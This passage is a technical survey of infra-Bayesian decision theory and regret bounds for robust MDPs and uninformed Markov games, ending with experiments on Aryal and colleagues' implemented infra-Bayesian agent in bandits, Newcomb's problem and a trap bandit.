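When there are only a few actions, learning this way takes little computation. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that an agent can learn any class of bandit hypotheses by playing the action with the best average reward so far and trying the others less and less often. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits, where an opponent controls the rewards, achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$ with $K$ actions.

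That bound is useless when the actions are policies. With five states, two actions and ten steps, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, deterministic policies that depend on the state and the step. A learner has to use the structure of its hypotheses to learn about many policies from a single outcome.

### A lock that the learner cannot open

The impossibility result that maximin regret avoids comes from Tian and co-authors. In 2021 they showed that comparing a learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight is hopeless in uninformed Markov games, in which a learner and an opponent move at the same time and the learner never sees the opponent's moves. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode. As Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, report the result, regret against the best policy in hindsight must be at least of the order of

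$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\big\}.$$

With 20 steps per episode, regret can therefore keep growing in proportion to $T$ for about a million episodes.

A combination lock illustrates the problem. The learner has to enter a secret code of $H$ binary digits, one per step. At each step it is in one of two states, depending on whether the code is right so far. Before every episode, the opponent tosses a coin for each step to decide which state means "right so far", then uses hidden moves to send the learner to the matching state. The learner therefore sees a random string of states whatever it enters, and can find out whether the whole code was right only from the reward at the end. The fixed policy of entering the correct code would have earned the full reward in every episode, but if $H$ is 20, the learner needs about half a million attempts on average to find that code.

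The opponent could have made every code fail, so the best guaranteed reward is zero. A learner that never opens the lock therefore has no maximin regret, and this measure gives it no incentive to open the lock even when the opponent has left a code that works.

### Optimism over sets

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits in which a vector of unknown numbers determines all the credal sets. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips are unknown constants. How residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema can change from day to day and may depend on the lights.

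The agent only has to learn the two constants. Its best worst-case policy uses the same timings at both crossings, because then the total waiting time doesn't depend on how the leisure trips divide between them. A model with fixed probabilities would not fit the changing trips. The usual adversarial methods need the reward to depend smoothly on the timings, but drivers may abruptly change route when a red light becomes too long.

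Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts a standard idea called optimism in the face of uncertainty:

1. The agent keeps the set of all parameter vectors that fit the data so far.
2. From this set it picks the vector whose best guaranteed reward is highest.
3. It repeats the best action for that vector and averages the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to shrink the set substantially in some direction.
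4. It discards the vectors that the average contradicts, and returns to step 2.

The true vector very probably stays in the set, so the optimistic guarantee is at least as high as the true one. If the outcomes are consistent with the optimistic vector, the agent earns at least its benchmark. If not, the agent can discard that vector, which can happen only a limited number of times. Kosoy proves that, with $Z$ unknown numbers, regret grows no faster than $Z^2\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and some constants that depend on the shape of the sets. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, which can be infinite.

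The proof requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 0.6". Inequalities can make learning much slower. Kosoy gives an example in which the outcomes lie in a $D$-dimensional ball and each hypothesis, in the limit, is a single linear inequality. Any learner's regret then grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. For $D = 21$ that is $T^{0.9}$, and at that rate halving the average regret per round takes about a thousand times as many rounds. It takes four times as many when regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

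Most of the computation in IUCB happens in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 maximises over all remaining vectors and all actions, and the quantity it maximises is a minimum over a credal set. To know when to end step 3, the agent has to find the remaining vector farthest from a given subspace. This means maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general. In the traffic example the agent could check a grid of values for the two constants, but with many unknowns the grid again becomes far too large. Kosoy ignores computational complexity in the analysis and leaves open when IUCB, or any other algorithm with low regret, can run efficiently.

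### Forecasting with a market

Appel and Kosoy's learner covers a much broader range of hypotheses. It combines an estimator that forecasts the outcome of each action with a rule that uses the forecasts to choose an action.

The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. A bettor wins money when outcomes fit its hypothesis better than they fit the odds. To measure the disagreement, the estimator uses the Hellinger distance $d$, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ satisfies

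$$d^2(P,Q) = 1 - \sum_o \sqrt{P(o)\,Q(o)}.$$

For each action, a bettor finds the distribution $P$ in its credal set closest to the market's forecast $Q$. When outcome $o$ occurs, the estimator multiplies the bettor's wealth by $\sqrt{P(o)/Q(o)} + d^2(P,Q)$.

Suppose the market gives a coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and a bettor hypothesizes that the probability is at least 0.8. The member of the bettor's set closest to the market's probability is 0.8, and $d^2$ is about 0.051. Heads multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.316 and tails by 0.684. If the market were right, the bettor would break even on average. If nature picks 0.8, the bettor's wealth grows by 19% per round on average, and if nature picks 0.9, by 25%. The bettor therefore profits on average from any probability nature picks within the set.

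The estimator sets the odds so that the total wealth of all bettors stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can end up with more than the whole, so a true hypothesis can't keep making large profits, and the forecasts must come close to its credal sets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and a true hypothesis over the whole run is at most

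$$\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 19, however many rounds there are. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating, so replacing single distributions with sets adds little to the data needed for prediction.

A forecast can lie inside the true credal set and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis puts the average reward of some action at 0.7 or more, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecasts fit the hypothesis, but the agent overestimates its average reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecasts. This bettor limits the total overestimate over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

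### Choosing between earning and learning

The second part of the learner picks a probability distribution $p$ over actions. It uses a decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and co-authors had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. One version is

$$\min_{p}\max_{M}\Big(\max_{a} f^{M}(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\hat f(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[d^2(a,M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\hat f(a)$ is the reward that the market forecasts for action $a$, and $d(a,M)$ is the distance from the forecast to the closest member of $M(a)$. The first two terms give the agent's expected shortfall if $M$ is true. The last term offsets this shortfall with the value of information, since a large distance means that the agent will soon be able to tell $M$ from the forecast. $\gamma$ sets the weight of information relative to reward. Under a good $p$, every hypothesis either implies a small shortfall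 or is easy to test.

In the example of the two slot machines, if the market forecasts that the second machine pays 40% of the time, two hypotheses remain: the machine pays exactly 40% of the time, or it pays at least 70% of the time. An agent that always plays the first machine never tests the second hypothesis, and loses 0.2 units per round if that hypothesis is true. With $\gamma = 50$, the best compromise is to play the second machine in 8.6% of rounds, which loses 0.0086 units per round if the forecast is right. If the forecast stays at 40%, the agent can drop the second hypothesis with 99% confidence after about 1,500 rounds.

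The full algorithm sets the exchange rate automatically and considers only hypotheses whose accumulated distance from the forecasts is still within the bound. Appel and Kosoy prove that if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to the distance allowed per round, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Conversely, they prove that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of that distance, no learner can keep regret below $T^a$ for any fixed $a < 1$. Together, the two results determine which problems are learnable in this sense, provided that accurate forecasts are possible, but they don't always give the exact rate. In one case the upper bound is $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is $\sqrt{T}$.

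For the linear bandits that IUCB handles, the new theory reduces the factor $Z^2$ in the regret bound to $Z$. With ten unknown numbers, the bound falls by a factor of ten, so the number of rounds that guarantees a given average shortfall falls by a factor of a hundred.

Needing less data does not reduce the computation. For every action, the estimator must solve a minimisation problem with one term for each bettor and one variable for each outcome. These problems are convex, so they are manageable when there are few actions, bettors and outcomes. The agent must then optimise over distributions on all actions while checking every remaining hypothesis. For episodic robust MDPs, the actions are policies and the outcomes are whole episodes. The example with five states, two actions and ten steps has about $10^{10}$ possible sequences of states and actions, in addition to its $10^{15}$ policies.

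Appel and Kosoy shorten this calculation in two ways, but it is still slow. They prove that a single policy can achieve a low coefficient, so the agent needn't randomise over policies, though it still has to find that policy. They also replace each robust MDP with a simpler hypothesis that recommends one action for each state and step, and gives one linear inequality for the reward and next state that follow it. This inequality keeps what the guarantee requires and places no restrictions on other actions. But there are still $10^{15}$ ways to choose the recommended actions.

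### Fast algorithms and data-efficient ones

Tian and co-authors had already found a fast algorithm for a closely related problem. They measured regret against the Nash value, the most a learner can guarantee when both players move simultaneously and know the game. Their method, V-learning, runs a small bandit algorithm in each state, which learns from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. V-learning runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

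For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a total reward of about 1 per episode, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes. On the same reward scale, the bound of Tian and co-authors is $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy's bound grows more slowly with $T$ but faster with $S$, so it is smaller only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. For shorter runs, the algorithm of Tian and co-authors has the smaller regret bound as well as the faster computation.

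Appel and Kosoy ask whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. Such an algorithm is known for games in which the learner sees its opponent's moves. They consider that assumption unnatural here because an agent sees the outcome but not the distribution nature chose.

Two papers from 2026 study the hidden-move problem further. In February, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value, which limits the opponent to the policies it actually played. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the value of the best response to that policy, so the learner has to match the best policy for its actual environment. Their algorithm restarts V-learning when the opponent seems to have changed. If the opponent switches policy $L$ times in $T$ episodes, regret is at most of order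 $\sqrt{LT}$, and in the worst case it is still of order $T^{2/3}$. For three switches in a million episodes, these expressions give about 1,700 and 10,000.

In November, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) achieved the square-root rate against every opponent, with regret of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 to help develop the algorithm and the proofs.

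They also explain why V-learning has trouble going below $T^{2/3}$. Suppose the learner visits a state in each of a million episodes, and the state causes no loss for the first 990,000 and a loss of one unit per visit for the last 10,000. The learner's running average of the loss never exceeds 0.01. The estimates it passes back to the previous step add up to about 50 units over those last 10,000 episodes, while the true loss is 10,000. Forgetting old data sooner reduces this delay, but the learner has to relearn its decisions from fewer, noisier observations. Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed forgetting schedule of the February type avoids this trade-off. The proof covers only that family of algorithms and does not rule out other fast methods.

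The November algorithm avoids the delay by considering complete tables of future losses, with one number for each state. It keeps a weight for every candidate table, and each candidate has its own preferred actions. Before each episode, the learner solves a minimax problem to decide how to mix the candidates' preferred actions in each state. The mixture limits the gap between the candidates' predicted losses and the loss of the policy the learner follows, whatever the opponent does.

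The number of tables, $N$, grows exponentially with the number of states, and the algorithm needs memory proportional to $SAN$. A full run takes about $S^2TN^{7/2}$ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even a game with two states at each of five steps, played for 1,000 episodes, has about $6 \times 10^{26}$ tables. The algorithm therefore does not run in polynomial time, and Liu and colleagues list finding one that does as an open problem.

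| Algorithm | Benchmark | Growth of regret in the worst case | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and co-authors, 2021 | Nash value, simultaneous moves | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Maximin value, nature sees each action | $\sqrt{T}$ | No |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | Empirical Nash value | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | Empirical Nash value | $\sqrt{T}$ | No |

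### Whether the protocols match

The rates in the table belong to slightly different problems. In a robust MDP, nature responds to the action the agent has just taken, but in an uninformed Markov game the opponent moves without seeing it. Suppose the learner wins one unit if its coin shows the same side as the opponent's. If they choose simultaneously, the learner can guarantee half a unit per round on average by choosing a side at random. If the opponent chooses after seeing the learner's coin, the learner can guarantee only zero. A learner that loses every round therefore has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure, but it falls short of the Nash value by half a unit per round.

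Appel and Kosoy describe the setting of Tian and co-authors as a special case of their own, reasoning that robust MDPs are equivalent to zero-sum games. Appel and Kosoy's general framework can represent simultaneous moves if each action is a randomised policy and nature doesn't see the agent's random draws. But their square-root bound for robust MDPs uses the lower benchmark, so it does not apply to simultaneous games, as both 2026 papers point out.

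The match is closer in the other direction. A robust MDP becomes a simultaneous game if each hidden move specifies nature's response to every possible action. This leaves the guaranteed value unchanged. It creates a vast number of hidden moves, but the November bound doesn't depend on how many there are. However, the opponent in the November paper fixes its policy before the episode, and that policy depends only on the current state and step, while nature in Appel and Kosoy's protocol can react to everything that has happened within the episode. The November theorem therefore doesn't cover their problem as stated, and even if it did, its running time would leave their question open.

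### How much the guarantees are worth

Even a fast learner with low maximin regret might behave strangely. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that touches a hot stove after unexplained good luck.

The essay considers an obvious repair, adding hypotheses of the form "the stove burns, and the average loss from everything else is at most $x$ per turn" for many values of $x$. But it is hard to specify the period over which to average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to refer to the agent's discount factor. Hypotheses could then also include "the stove burns you for half your life and afterwards turns things to gold", which an agent can test only by wasting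 half its life.

Computing the best policy exactly wouldn't solve the problem either. Matolcsi imagines an agent whose observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent takes a wasteful action until some later turn. The promise turns out to be false, and another false promise follows. If the agent's prior gives such messages a reasonable probability only under hypotheses that make the promises true, the agent can keep complying for much of its life. A Bayesian with a similar prior has the same weakness. Matolcsi suggests that a prior favouring simple hypotheses might fix the problem for both agents, so the example doesn't clearly support either theory.

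In the discussion of the essay, Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, because it is testing hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes useful. People who experimented with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the example has already learned that the stove burns, and that a change in the weather should not make it disregard that.

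Kosoy conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't forbid touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it. An optimistic learner follows the best policy for some hypothesis that still fits the data, so it touches the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes that worthwhile. The argument assumes the policy is sensible in situations the hypothesis treats as impossible or irrelevant, where many policies can be equally good.

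To remove that assumption, Kosoy proposed requiring agents to converge on policies that remain optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. Kosoy then withdrew the proposal because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch a hot stove occasionally, because it can never rule out every way that might help.

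Liu and colleagues' February benchmark addresses part of Matolcsi's complaint for small games with visible states. If the environment turns out to be better than the worst case and stays that way, the benchmark rises, so a learner that keeps taking a harmful action, such as touching a hot stove, has high regret. The agent doesn't need an extra hypothesis to account for the better conditions. No comparable result exists for partly hidden states or general set-valued hypotheses.

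Matolcsi also doubts that a realistic agent could hold enough detailed hypotheses to make its guarantees strong. Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and tractable. The prior over all programs with a bounded running time is intractable only because of hardness assumptions that might not apply to some variation of it, and the success of deep learning in many domains suggests that simple algorithms can learn a great deal. But the deep learning evidence comes from networks trained on ordinary prediction and reward, and the fast algorithms known for robust MDPs still keep separate estimates for every state.

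## The first implemented infra-Bayesian agent, 2026

Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026 and revised the paper in August. Their program handles only stateless problems, such as bandits, in which an action doesn't change the situation the agent faces next. The agent's beliefs are more complicated than credal sets, because an agent that plans for the worst case can't simply apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set.

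### A-measures and infradistributions

Under a given policy, each environment yields a probability distribution $\mu$ over complete histories. Let $f$ be the total reward in each history, scaled between 0 and 1. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$ with a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$, and the policy's value under it is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$.

An infradistribution $H$ is a closed convex set of a-measures, which the agent evaluates by its worst member:

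$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_H[f] = \min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in H}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

Kosoy and Appel also require normalisation, which means that this value is 0 if the reward is 0 in every history and 1 if the reward is 1 in every history. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

Suppose the agent has observed a history $h$, and let $g$ be the reward that its policy earns in histories that do not begin with $h$. The update changes each a-measure as follows:

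$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu_h,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g\cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{not } h}]\big).$$

Here $\mu_h$ keeps only the probability of histories that begin with $h$, without scaling it back up to one. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{not } h}$ is 1 for histories that do not begin with $h$ and 0 otherwise. The update therefore moves value from the branches that the observation has ruled out into the offset.

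To normalise the result, the agent subtracts the same constant from every offset and divides every scale and offset by the same positive number. This doesn't change how it ranks its options. The division fails only when the worst-case value doesn't depend on the reward the agent earns from then on, in which case its choices no longer matter.

### A plan that survives the observation

A workshop manager has a machine that is either worn or sound, and has no basis for assigning a probability to either. A warning light will come on red or green. If it is green, the machine just runs, and if it is red, the manager can overhaul the machine or run it at half speed.

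| | Worn machine | Sound machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a red light | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward after green | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward after red with an overhaul | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward after red at half speed | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the light comes on, a plan to overhaul after red has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 if the machine is worn, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72 if it is sound. A plan to use half speed after red has an expected value of 0.3 if the machine is worn and 0.76 if it is sound. The maxmin plan is to overhaul, because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.3.

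Suppose the light comes on red and the manager applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The overhaul then has a worst case of 0 and half speed has a worst case of 0.4, so the manager abandons the plan. Always reasoning this way lowers the manager's guarantee from 0.5 to 0.3.

Scaling each distribution by the probability it gave to the red light does not help. The overhaul is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the machine is worn and 0 if it is sound, while half speed is worth 0.2 if it is worn and 0.04 if it is sound. A red light was unlikely if the machine was sound, so the values for that case are small after red and it looks like the worst case.

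The offsets correct this by adding back what each machine would have earned through green lights, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a worn machine and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a sound one. This restores the original values.

| Method after a red light | Worst case of overhaul | Worst case of half speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each distribution | 0 | 0.40 | Half speed |
| Scale only | 0 | 0.04 | Half speed |
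| Scale and offset | 0.50 | 0.30 | Overhaul |

The agreement holds in general, because updating only regroups the terms that add up to a policy's value. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent that plans to do something after an observation still prefers to do it once it has made the observation. An agent with a single distribution needs only Bayes' rule for this, since its offset adds the same constant to every option.

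*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains the conflict as a confusion between two games against a bookie. In one game, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the agent observes anything, and the agent should keep to its original plan. In the other, the bookie picks after seeing the observation, and the agent should apply Bayes' rule to every distribution. In the workshop, the machine was already worn or sound before the light came on, so the first game is the right model.

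An agent sometimes does better by ignoring an observation. Grünwald and Halpern discuss an example from Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first. Suppose the second toss still has an even chance of heads overall, and a bet on it wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails, so the bet is worth 10 cents on average. Once the agent has seen the first toss, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that updates each distribution separately then refuses the bet, however the first toss landed. With offsets, the agent still accepts it, because any dependence that makes the bet bad after heads makes it correspondingly good after tails.

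Kosoy argues that an agent should honour a plan it made when it knew less because regret bounds measure performance from the starting point. An algorithm designed to meet those bounds should therefore stay consistent with that point. The rule predates infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent one from 1993.

The rule requires more information than Bayes' rule does, because the offsets depend on the reward function and on what the agent would have done in the other branches. Two infra-Bayesian agents that start with the same set and see the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if they have different goals.

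### What the program stores

Aryal and colleagues' agent can combine beliefs in two ways. A classical mixture gives each component a weight, and is ordinary Bayesian averaging if every component is a single distribution. A Knightian mixture is an unweighted union, which the agent evaluates by its worst component. The two kinds of mixture can be nested in any order.

A convex set usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only its extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of others. This is enough because a policy's value is linear in the a-measure, so its minimum always occurs at an extreme point. The program also drops points that can never be the worst case. In the workshop example, after normalisation, the worn machine has scale 1 and offset 0, and the sound machine has scale 0.2 and offset 1.24. Rewards are at most 1, so the sound machine can no longer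 be the worst case and a program can delete it.

Updating is also linear, so if an a-measure is a 30–70 mixture of two others, its updated version is the same mixture of their updated versions. An update therefore creates no new extreme points, and the program only has to update the points it already stores.

In a bandit whose levers pay 1 or 0, the program stores only the number of pulls $N$ and rewards $R$ for each lever instead of the whole history. For each lever, a distribution is a list of possible payout probabilities $p_i$ with weights $c_i$, and the probability of the observed sequence is

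$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i^{R}(1-p_i)^{N-R}.$$

With equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7, the sequence of two rewards and one failure has a probability of 0.105. The same formula gives 0.0609 for that sequence followed by another reward, so the predicted chance of a reward is 0.0609/0.105 = 0.58. Bayes' rule gives the same result, and the program gets it by changing only two whole numbers.

### Counting the combinations

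Storing extreme points can still take a lot of memory when an agent combines many hypotheses. Suppose it has $n$ infradistributions $H_1, \dots, H_n$ with weights $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_n$, each with $k$ extreme points. Each member of their mixture is a weighted average of one a-measure from each set. Every extreme point of the mixture averages one extreme point from each set, so the mixture can have up to $k^n$ extreme points. Twenty hypotheses with three extreme points each can produce up to 3.5 billion.

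The number of extreme points in the mixture depends on whether the hypotheses are uncertain about the same quantity or different ones. If twenty hypotheses each give an interval for the same coin's chance of heads, the mixture is also an interval and has two extreme points. If each instead gives an interval for a different lever's payout, the mixture is a box whose $2^{20}$ corners are its extreme points.

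*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) shows the same growth. In its example of a robot that moves between three points, each unknown probability lies in an interval, and the program goes through every combination of endpoints. Two unknowns give four combinations, and a version with two unknowns for each of two moves gives sixteen. Each unknown has a name, and every use of that name refers to the same quantity.

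To evaluate a policy, however, an agent doesn't need the list of combinations. Write $a(f)$ for the value that an a-measure $a$ gives to the reward $f$. Then

$$\min_{a_1\in H_1,\dots,a_n\in H_n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i\,a_i(f)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i\min_{a_i\in H_i}a_i(f).$$

The two sides are equal because the choice of each $a_i$ affects only the $i$-th term. With twenty hypotheses and three extreme points each, the agent computes 60 values instead of 3.5 billion.

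The saving lasts after updates. An agent can update each hypothesis separately and multiply its weight by

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{H_i}[1 \text{ after } h,\; g \text{ elsewhere}] - \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{H_i}[0 \text{ after } h,\; g \text{ elsewhere}].$$

This difference replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and equals it when $H_i$ is a single distribution. It measures how much can still be gained or lost after $h$ under the hypothesis, so a hypothesis gets zero weight if it implies that nothing the agent does can matter any more.

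The agent has to choose one policy for all the hypotheses together, so this choice does not split up in the same way. Aryal and colleagues' program compares a fixed list of candidate policies at every step. With two levers, spacing the probabilities of pulling each lever 1% apart gives 101 candidates. If there are also 60 a-measures, each with 100 possible payout probabilities, one decision takes about 600,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do easily. With ten levers, the same spacing gives about four trillion candidates.

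For an ordinary bandit with a short list of extreme points, linear programming could replace the grid, because each a-measure's value is linear in the probabilities of pulling the levers. A grid is more useful when the environment responds to the policy. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a traveller flees to one of two cities and Death goes to the city where it expects the traveller. If the traveller picks the first city with probability $p$, and Death can predict $p$ but not the choice itself, they meet with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$. Linear programming does not apply directly because this expression is quadratic in $p$. Aryal and colleagues report that their method finds optimal policies in this puzzle and several similar ones, some of which require randomising.

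### Checks against Bayes and an interval bandit

In the first experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and uniform prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents made the same choices in four two-lever bandits and had identical regret curves. Taking the minimum over a single a-measure has no effect, so this test confirms that the code is correct but doesn't compare the two theories.

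The second experiment added Knightian uncertainty. Lever 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks both probabilities anew in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2 because its lowest possible probability is higher. Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls lever 1, and loses 0.5 per round relative to the better lever if they are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per round relative to the better lever.

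A Bayesian agent with a less extreme prior would have done equally well. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the region also favours lever 2, since the midpoints of the intervals are 0.5 and 0.6. They argue that the infra-Bayesian agent can act on the intervals alone, whereas the Bayesian also needs a prior.

Worst-case regret is also an odd way to score a maxmin agent, which maximises guaranteed reward instead. An agent that minimised worst-case regret would pull lever 2 with probability 5/8, and its largest expected loss relative to the better lever would be about 0.19 per round. Its guaranteed reward would be 0.3625 per round, compared with the maxmin agent's 0.4.

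The infra-Bayesian agent in this experiment never learns from its results. Even if lever 1 paid out more often than lever 2 for a thousand rounds, the mechanism could lower lever 1's chance to 0.3 as soon as the agent switched. Aryal and colleagues therefore call staying with lever 2 the correct behaviour. But an agent that accepts a slightly weaker guarantee can do much better in favourable conditions. One example is Exp3, the adversarial-bandit algorithm that Kosoy and Pathak use when there are finitely many levers. Over a long run, it would earn at least close to 0.4 per round, and close to 0.7 if lever 1's chance stayed at 0.7 and lever 2's at 0.4.

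### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. The transparent box always contains $1. The opaque one contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy and has an accuracy $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, its expected reward in dollars is

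$$10\big[(2\alpha-1)p + 1-\alpha\big] + (1-p).$$

The expected reward rises with $p$, the probability of taking one box, if the prediction accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and falls if it is below. With an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns \$9 on average and taking both earns \$2. In simulations, the agent chose the better option at every accuracy and earned the optimal average reward.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it counts only what an action causes, and the action can't change a prediction that has already been made. The infra-Bayesian agent does better because it evaluates whole policies and its model represents how the prediction depends on the policy. The agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so the test involves no learning. Its pessimism doesn't affect the choice either, and a Bayesian agent that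 evaluated policies with the same model would choose the same way.

Kosoy and Appel's theory can also represent a perfect predictor by having the agent assume the worst case among several environments, one for each policy the predictor might foresee. If the agent contradicts the foreseen policy, it receives the highest possible reward, so that environment is never the worst case. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case for taking one box is then a full opaque box, and the worst case for taking both is an empty one.

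This construction can give wrong answers when a mistaken prediction would keep the agent from reaching the choice that would prove the prediction wrong. It also needs as many environments as there are deterministic policies. Newcomb's problem needs only two, but the number soon becomes unmanageable in problems with several turns.

### The trap bandit

The last experiment combines learning with Knightian uncertainty. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better lever sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The published regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this on each pull and runs of 100 pulls.

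The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which lever is better, but does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues compared its ordinary regret with that of two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent pulls the lever with the higher expected reward on the next pull, and a Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

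| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
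| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian with a correct prior performs exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. Catastrophes become common only when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong. The trap lowers the better lever's expected reward by 10, so a Bayesian that assigns probability $r$ to a risky world values that lever at $0.7 - 10r$ and the other at 0.3. It avoids the better lever whenever $r$ is above 4%. A prior of 5% would therefore have produced cautious behaviour, although it is almost as far from the correct 99% as the 1% that Aryal and colleagues tested.

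In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse lever in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls out of 100. The agent learns which lever gives a reward more often and then avoids it, because that lever is the trapped one if the world is risky.

Including the rare disasters, which the medians don't reflect, doesn't reverse the comparison. Risky worlds make up only 1% of the total, so even if the greedy Bayesian lost the maximum of 960 in every one of them, its average regret would rise by about 10. The infra-Bayesian agent's average would still be several times higher.

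An infra-Bayesian agent can reduce this loss by putting a prior on its hypotheses. Suppose it gives a weight $w$ to "the world may be safe or risky" and the rest to "the world is safe". It then values the better lever at $0.7 - 10w$, so it also pulls that lever if $w$ is below 4%. Someone still has to choose $w$, and a badly chosen $w$ leads to the same catastrophes as a badly chosen Bayesian prior.

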